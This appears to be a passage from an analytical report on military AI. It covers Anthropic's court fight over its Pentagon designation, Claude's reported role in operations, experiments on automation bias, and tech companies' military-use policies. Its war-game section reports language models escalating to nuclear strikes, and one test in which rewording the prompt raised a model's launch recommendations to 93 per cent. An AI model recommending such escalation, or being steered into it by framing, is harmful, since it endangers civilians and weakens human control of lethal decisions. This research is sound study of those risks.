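| Early decision | 26 March 2026: court suspends the measures | 8 April 2026: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main decision | 27 August 2026: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September 2026: Anthropic loses by two votes to one |
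| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company was not a supply-chain risk as the older law defines it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Anthropic had accepted from the start. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted that the government was expected to appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected that Lin had discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand of a supplier it depends on. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business,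 but that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a company "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. In September the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States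 Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

The results only partly match the party of the president who appointed each judge. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed the two judges in the Washington majority, but Henderson has been on that court since George H. W. Bush's presidency.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress had required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel decisions that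 favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. However, courts of appeals reject nearly all such requests, so three cases are weak evidence for this forecast.

The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the designation under the 2018 law still stood at the beginning of December 2026. The Pentagon does not buy from Anthropic, and its contractors may not use Claude in their military work. In April, after the first decision in each case, the government technology publication MeriTalk described the same limits. It reported that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and that civilian agencies could still work with Anthropic. Michael confirmed after the California ruling that the company was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

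Anthropic kept its two red lines at considerable cost, but as after Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them was untrue. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

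OpenAI published parts of the contract. They allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had rejected, but with restrictions. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's restriction was a flat prohibition, whereas OpenAI's depends on the government's own rules, which allow some autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the defence secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the Pentagon's directive on these weapons. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the restriction.

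After criticism, OpenAI amended the surveillance terms in early March. The new wording, which Privacy International quotes, bars anyone from "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans at home. The amendment also covers data bought from brokers, one of Anthropic's main concerns. The word "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while watching someone else. Like Anthropic's restriction, the clause does not protect foreigners. Privacy International criticises the companies for treating their users outside the United States as acceptable collateral.

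OpenAI also says that its models will run only in the cloud, with safety software that it operates itself and with cleared employees involved. If this works as described, OpenAI is more likely to notice a forbidden use than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more control over a running model than Anthropic had, although supplier control was the danger Michael cited when he recommended excluding Anthropic.

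### A drone swarm and the limits of "fully autonomous"

PAX and Privacy International also criticise Anthropic, whose limits they consider ambiguous. They cite a Pentagon competition with USD 100 million in prizes for drone swarms that a commander can control by voice. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), Anthropic entered the competition in early 2026, during the negotiations over its red lines.

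Under Anthropic's proposal, Claude would have turned spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinated the drones. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* adds that the proposal ruled out using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, that people could have monitored the system and shut it down, and that Anthropic did not win. On those facts, the proposal is consistent with the company's stated position.

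The criticism still has some force. Suppose a commander tells a swarm to search a valley and destroy any rocket launchers it finds. Claude passes on the order, and another company's program recognises a launcher and attacks it. Claude is then part of an autonomous weapon, even though it did not choose the target. Anthropic's restriction on "fully autonomous weapons" could cover the whole system or only the model's own task, and the wording does not specify which, so it is unclear whether the restriction applies here.

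OpenAI has the same problem. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead its work on geopolitics, notes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company promised only that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons, while taking part in a drone-swarm trial. She expects OpenAI to accept its models as components of such weapons and to look for a permitted role for them.

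The term "mass surveillance" is no clearer. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for the control of military robots, told Scientific American that any mass data collection an AI examines is in some sense mass surveillance. Under that definition, Anthropic would have banned much ordinary intelligence analysis whenever the data included Americans, which it evidently did not intend. Neither restriction covered decision-support systems, so even if Anthropic had won the dispute completely, Claude could still have helped prepare thousands of strikes.

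### Claude in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February, citing anonymous sources, that the forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Axios published a similar account. Neither outlet established what Claude did, which could have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid. Anthropic declined to say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation.

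The court records provide some indirect support. Michael stated that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation. He did not name the operation there, but press reports identify it as the raid on Caracas and the supplier as Palantir. The Pentagon presented the conversation as evidence that Anthropic might interfere in a war. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

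### Claude in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The *Journal* reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the campaign to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. This use did not breach the order, which gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, though headlines stressed that it came hours after the ban.

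*The Washington Post* gave more detail a few days later. According to its sources, the Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. This is the most specific public claim about Claude's role, but it describes the combined system. Claude may have proposed or ranked targets itself, or Maven's other software may have done most of this work while Claude contributed little more than summaries of the related reports.

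Officials confirmed less. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using "advanced AI tools" to sort through large amounts of data, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name Claude. In an April order reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges in Washington wrote that the military had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. The order confirms that the military used Claude in operations, but does not link it to Venezuela or Iran.

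The reports about Iran are credible because two newspapers with good military sources published them, Claude was available in Maven, and government lawyers described the difficulty of removing it. But they are not enough to show that Claude chose a target in any meaningful sense. That would require knowing what an officer asked, what Claude answered, who checked the answer, and whether the strike would have gone ahead without it. The Pentagon and its contractors may have logs of the questions and answers, but Anthropic cannot read them.

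On the war's first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible and had traced the mistake to outdated intelligence about the site, which had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It is not publicly known whether Claude or any other model processed that intelligence. A language model summarising it would probably have repeated the error unless it also received newer, conflicting information.

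## Exercises and experiments on human control of AI recommendations

The most sweeping of the six findings in "When Algorithms Go to War" is that decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible. PAX and Privacy International support it mainly with quotations and with cases such as Lavender, where one Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds checking each suggestion. A case can prove that control failed once, but to find out how often it fails, and why, researchers have to give people advice already known to the researchers to be right or wrong and count how many follow it. Several teams have done this, though rarely with soldiers.

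### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen aboard.

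The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the ship's computers recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was diving towards them.

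An officer's approval rate doesn't show whether they are using an AI system well. Someone who approves 95 of 100 suggestions may be approving them without checking, or the system may be right 95 times out of 100. Experimenters therefore include some wrong advice on purpose to see whether officers reject it.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether the plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively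 tested or still in training.

They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022. The results below are for the five easier rounds, in which all three features were visible.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
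| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The headline results of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent include rounds in which the AI was right, so the last row is a better measure of automation bias. On either measure, the cadets gave in to bad advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and they conclude that aversion is the more common problem. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. The cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so the five easier ones should have produced:

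236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519 rounds with AI advice

That is almost exactly the 516 in the results, which suggests that the researchers counted every such round, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and heard the AI agree would count as having rejected its advice, because the cadet kept the same answer. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

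The comparison with the public has weaknesses too. With two possible answers, 52 per cent correct is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, and the difference remained. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between.

The result is harder to apply to a real target room because the cadets formed their own opinion before they heard the AI's recommendation. An officer who works through a machine's list sees the suggestion first and may never form an independent view. The cadets also had no commander demanding more targets.

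Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed it was well tested. Relying more on such an adviser is sensible if the testing was good. The finding seems relevant to real operations, because a commander who announces that a system is 90 per cent accurate changes how carefully the staff will check it, whether or not the number is right.

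Holbrook and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, 558 civilians saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or not. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember what it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. They had only their memory, whereas the cadets could compare the wing and tail with a guide. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people resist bad advice much better when they can check it.

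Research outside the military also gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, but it also cites a study in which physicians dropped correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

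Horowitz and Kahn's original experiment, with 9,000 adults, helps explain some of the disagreement. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of people who write software with AI tools, cites seven earlier papers as robust evidence that time pressure also makes people rely more on outside tools. Armies buy decision-support software largely to save time, so they will often use it under time pressure, when people check it least.

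### Where "20 people instead of 2,000" comes from

The comparison between a 20-person team using the Maven Smart System and the 2,000 staff of the Iraq war goes back at least to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The study examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, confirming that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to artillery or aircraft. The exercises began with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets.

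The Iraq unit in the comparison was the *time-critical targeting cell*, which dealt with targets that might soon move. Probasco writes that it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". It is unclear from this whether all of them chose targets or whether many worked elsewhere and sent in intelligence. The smaller number also excludes the people who worked on the software, which at least 21 companies helped to build.

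She writes that the corps matched this cell's performance, but she does not define "performance" or give an error rate. The corps' commander judged the project by how efficient targeting became, so the claim is probably about speed and volume. Her evidence is a visit to one exercise in June 2023 and interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, most of whom had worked on the system and had reason to be proud of it.

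Kahn and colleagues overstate the claim. They cite Probasco for the statement that Maven cut "the time needed to accurately target by a factor of 100", but the factor of 100 is the ratio of 2,000 people to 20, not a measure of time or accuracy.

The Army had some accuracy figures, but only for the image-recognition models. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer models may do much better. At the reported rates, though, a small cell processing targets quickly would have had to either catch many of the software's mistakes or let them through, and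 the staffing comparison does not show which happened.

Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. In an estimate repeated in Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, a senior targeting officer said he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. Even without the system, he had little time for the final decision, so most of the checking had to happen before a target reached him.

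### The Air Force's tests

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called DASH, which test plans for attacking a target rather than the choice of target. The U.S. Department of War says that in the second experiment, in 2025, programs from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that recommendations took less than ten seconds. But not all the plans would have worked, according to a general's speech reported in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

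In the third experiment, human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable, according to Nellis Air Force Base. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts these results with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors.

These results are better evidence for AI than a manufacturer's demonstration, because people did the same task for comparison. However, the Air Force measured the best of its machines against typical human performance. Also, a "viable" plan is one that would work with the available fuel, weapons and time, so a plan to attack the wrong house could count as viable.

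The number of solutions is itself a problem for human control. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions and the officer would look at the top few, so the ranking would largely determine the choice.

### Language models in war games

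Commanders can now ask language models what to do in a crisis, so several researchers have tested what the models recommend. Many of these tests involve nuclear war, although seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated unpredictably and sometimes used nuclear weapons.

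In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, and no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

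Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much less aggressive answers by asking models for advice instead. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The model that most often recommended using a nuclear weapon did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

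A game offers many chances to use a weapon, so some of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. At 2 per cent a turn, and if the turns were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28, or 28 per cent

This is still far below 64 per cent. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models played leaders who could win or lose against an opponent that was also escalating.

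Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows that a small change can alter a model's advice. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language. The game favoured launching, because it guaranteed victory and the prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game partly because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

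We can't predict from any of this what a model would recommend in a real headquarters, with real intelligence and a different prompt. Nobody in the three studies from 2026 received the advice and decided whether to take it, so the studies don't test human control either. They do show a difficulty that a human reviewer would face. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to the same model five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. An officer who asks once sees a single, well-argued answer and has no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Asking several times, or asking several models, would reveal the inconsistency with little effort.

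### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Suppose a system suggests 100 targets and one officer has to review them all:

100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

100 × 10 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours

In 20 seconds, the officer can read a summary and look at one picture or listen to a few words of a recording. That is enough time to notice that the coordinates lie in the sea or that a supposed male fighter has a woman's voice, but not to find out why the system made the suggestion. The officer can therefore catch only mistakes that are evident from the summary, picture or recording.

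In ten minutes, the officer can open the reports behind the suggestion and see how old they are, compare a recent satellite image with the one on file, and check whether a phone still belongs to the same person. If two sources seem to agree, the officer can find out whether one copied the other. Watching a house long enough to learn who lives there takes hours or days, so a ten-minute check can only review existing intelligence.

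More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In August 2021, American analysts in Kabul followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours, convinced that it belonged to Islamic State. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, since the analysts read everything the driver did as support for what they already believed. Having a second person argue against the strike may improve the decision more than another hour would.

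Ten-minute reviews are also feasible in a large war. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that American forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 targets would take 83 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. Even the first day's 1,000 targets would have needed only 21 people, and reviewers could have checked most fixed sites, such as the girls' school in Minab, before the war. Trained reviewers are scarce, and there is no time for a ten-minute review when a missile launcher is about to drive away, but for buildings and other fixed targets, limiting the check to 20 seconds is a staffing decision.

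### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI reply that people are poor at this work without help. They get tired and frightened, and they miss things. The Vincennes crew, for example, would have done better to believe their instruments. Larry Lewis studied civilian casualties for the US military and found that misidentification was a leading cause of those in Afghanistan. He has argued that AI could help prevent it. Software could warn that a building on the target list has become a school or that people have walked into the path of a bomb. It could also find a smaller weapon that would do the same job.

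The argument is plausible, and the Air Force's tests support one part of it, since software can evidently beat people at some planning tasks. The evidence on identification is weaker. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the software tells civilians apart from friendly and enemy forces, but gives no test results. Whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter depends on what he does and whom he works for, which a camera often can't show. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran.

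Better identification could also coincide with more civilian deaths. Suppose an army without the software strikes 50 targets a day and 10 per cent are mistakes. With it, the error rate falls to 5 per cent, but the army now strikes 500:

50 × 0.10 = 5 mistaken strikes a day

500 × 0.05 = 25 mistaken strikes a day

With these numbers, both sides of the argument would be right, because each strike has become safer but five times as many go wrong. To test the claim in practice, an army would have to publish its civilian casualties, per strike and in total, for similar operations with and without the software.

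### Impossible, weaker or dependent on orders?

Calling human control "impossible" is too strong, since West Point cadets who had ten seconds or less to look at each aircraft rarely gave up a right answer on an AI's advice. "Weaker" describes the control Holbrook's participants had, and probably that of any officer who has to approve a long list without seeing the evidence behind it. It remains unproven that decision-support systems weaken human control in general, because none of these experiments compared the same targeting staff with and without the software.

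The evidence best fits the view that human control depends on the system's design and the orders given to its operators. An army can have officers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, show them the original intelligence and give them enough time to read it, or it can order them to approve whatever the system recommends. Kahn and colleagues point out that instructions to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants could lead to bad results even if no operator had any automation bias. In that case, better operator training would not help much, and the commanders who wrote the instructions would be the ones to hold responsible.

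## Company policies on military use and personal data

PAX and Privacy International's second finding is that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". This finding depends mostly on Google and Meta, which published prohibitions and later dropped or loosened them, because few of the seventeen companies ever refused military work on principle. The five arms producers make their money from it, Palantir and Anduril sought it from the start, and Amazon never promised to refuse it.

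### What Google promised in 2018

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, a week after telling staff that it would leave Project Maven. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
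- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, quoted Pichai's description of the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Journalists disagreed about how concrete they were. AP reported in its headline that Google would not use AI for weapons or surveillance, although the company had ruled out only surveillance that breaks international norms. Kelleher (2018) was more sceptical, titling his article *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Pichai's most important statement for Google's later business was that the company would keep working with armed forces "in many other areas", such as cybersecurity,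 training, and search and rescue, as AFP reported in *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

The prohibition on weapons in Google's 2018 principles was narrower than it sounded because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. Google could have argued that even Project Maven complied, since software that marks vehicles in drone video is for sorting images. A cloud platform has no single purpose, and Google won shares of Project Nimbus in 2021 and the Pentagon's JWCC cloud contract in 2022 without having to change the principles.

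### What changed in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Google now says it develops AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and that it uses human oversight and due diligence to stay in line with international law and human rights.

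Google's new test resembles the first item on its old list, which also weighed benefits against risks, but the flat prohibitions are gone. Outsiders could have checked the promise not to build weapons by looking for weapons Google had built, but they can't check whether the company, which now makes the judgment itself, has correctly weighed the benefits of a targeting program. PAX and Privacy International therefore fairly describe Google as having "abandoned" its rule on weapons.

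An older promise against military use had already weakened. When Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the founders secured a promise that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. Google later merged DeepMind with its other AI research and sold the resulting models through its cloud business, which has military customers. Demis Hassabis, one of those founders, co-wrote the 2025 post announcing the new principles.

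### Meta and OpenAI

In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to defence agencies and their contractors in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2025 it added several European and Asian allies, NATO and the institutions of the EU. The licence still prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses for everyone else, so whether Meta allows these uses now depends on who the customer is.

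Days before the first announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said that they had no permission, but it could do little else, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers. The ban on military use had therefore mainly stopped organisations that obey licences, such as the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. Meta could reasonably conclude that its rule was restricting the American military more than the Chinese one, though it might also have asked whether it should publish the models at all.

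The phrase "legal red lines" in the finding fits Meta best, since Meta could in principle sue someone who breaks its licence. Google's principles were a public statement of intent that probably nobody could have enforced in court.

OpenAI, which has no profile in the study, made a similar change in January 2024. It removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies and kept a narrower one on developing or using weapons. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, a briefing for pension funds, lists this with Google's revision as signs that large technology companies have reversed their earlier bans. (The briefing also dates Project Nimbus to March 2023, two years too late.)

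### The limits that some companies kept

"When Algorithms Go to War" reports that IBM refuses to take part in offensive weapons programmes. This is a real limit, but its scope depends on what counts as "offensive". Software that tracks incoming missiles for defence can also locate the launchers for a counter-attack. The limit also leaves IBM free to sell computing to an intelligence agency, which may use it to find people.

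Northrop Grumman has refused some export customers, giving up sales that competitors may take. American law already requires a licence for nearly all arms exports, so a refusal matters most when the government would have allowed the sale.

Microsoft enforced its terms in September 2025, when it disabled some services for Unit 8200. The company said that it does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. It acted only after the press had described the surveillance, and only against part of the ministry's business, but the fact that it acted suggests it had not abandoned this limit. Microsoft introduced stricter human rights checks on security contracts too late for the study to cover them.

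| Company | Published limit | What became of it | Does "abandoned" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons (2018) | Google dropped it in 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | Exceptions for the United States and its allies since 2024 | Mostly |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft disabled some services in 2025 | No |
| IBM | No offensive weapons programmes | Still its position in the study | No |
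| Northrop Grumman | Refuses some export customers | Still its practice in the study | No |
| SpaceX, Anduril | None that the study found | | No line to abandon |

Some of the best-known companies have abandoned their red lines. The pressure to do so has also grown, because under the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" rule, a supplier whose policy is stricter than the law must get an exception, change the policy or lose the contract, as Anthropic did.

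### How good is a good policy?

PAX and Privacy International also compare the companies' published policies on human rights and military customers. They rate AMD's and Microsoft's among the better ones and found none at SpaceX or Anduril. Investors and journalists can use the comparison to hold AMD to its stated policy, but they have no policy to cite against Anduril. The comparison covers only what the companies publish, and their conduct doesn't follow the same order.

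A US Senate subcommittee criticised AMD's checks on its distributors, and Microsoft stored the Israeli recordings for about three years despite having one of the better policies in the group. The study found no policy at SpaceX, yet the company cut off the Russian units that were using Starlink. Policies are still useful, because Microsoft's gave employees and critics a standard to cite, and the company eventually judged its own conduct by it. SpaceX's action depended on Elon Musk's judgement and an agreement with one government, so future customers can't use it to predict how the company will treat them.

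A company may also lack a public policy because it keeps its rules internal or believes the law is enough. Anduril's founders have argued for years that the government should set the limits, so they would probably consider a separate company policy a mistake.

### What the UN expects of a supplier

The study bases its comparison on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, every company should adopt a human rights policy, carry out human rights due diligence and help put right the harm it is responsible for. The principles are not a treaty, nobody can sue a company for ignoring them, and they do not forbid sales to armies.

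A company's responsibility extends to its business relationships, which expressly include relationships with states. How much it has to do depends on how close it is to the harm:

| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own staff unlawfully spy on people | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | It adapts a product for a customer that it knows will use it for unlawful spying | Stop its part, press the customer to stop, and help to provide a remedy |
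| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A customer misuses an ordinary service without the company's help | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

The difference between the second and third rows matters most for cloud companies, because only a company that contributed to the harm is expected to help pay for the damage. Providing an ordinary storage account would usually belong in the third row. If a supplier's engineers design a special secured area for an intelligence agency, the case is closer to the second, depending on what they knew or should have known. The UN human rights office has also advised that a company can move from the third row to the second if it learns of the harm and does nothing for a long time.

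The Guiding Principles use *leverage* to mean a company's ability to change what a customer does. It can come from a contract clause, a threat to withhold updates or a joint approach with other suppliers. A company without enough leverage should try to get more. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would itself hurt people, as it might if hospitals depended on the same service. A company that stays because the relationship is crucial to its business has to be able to show that it keeps trying to change the customer's conduct, and accept the consequences for its reputation.

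By this standard, the leaked terms of Project Nimbus suggest that Google and Amazon made a mistake in signing the contract. If it bars them from suspending a customer who breaks their rules, they gave up their strongest leverage before they could know what the customer would do over as many as 23 years. Companies are supposed to do due diligence before they sign. The principles also weaken the defence that a provider cannot see what its customers run. They call for more inquiry where the risk is severe, as it is in a war, so a company that has arranged not to know what its customers run has not met them.

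A serious weakness of these policies is that the company investigates itself. It decides which customers to examine, how hard to press them and what to publish, and military secrecy gives it a good excuse to publish little.

### The companies' case

When employees objected to the Army's headsets in February 2019, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies to protect the freedoms we enjoy". Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued more bluntly in a letter to investors the following year that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but they "do not know more about how society should be organized". On this view, a company that vetoes a lawful military use lets a few unelected executives make a decision that belongs to voters.

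This is a strong argument, and PAX and Privacy International are more vulnerable to it than they acknowledge. They warn against the power of a handful of firms, but they also want those firms to refuse certain customers and uses. When Musk declined to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea, he did roughly what a cautious ethics policy might have required, but his decision was also a striking example of private power over a war. The binding rules that the two organisations demand would resolve this conflict, because a legislature would then decide which customers and uses to prohibit.

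Until a legislature does, the democratic argument proves less than Nadella and Karp suggest. An election gives a government the right to decide what its forces do, but it does not oblige every company to sell to them, any more than it obliges every citizen to enlist. The people affected by a strike or a surveillance programme usually had no vote in that election, which is why international law protects them whatever the voters want. The argument also applies only to democracies, whereas Google has run data centres in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

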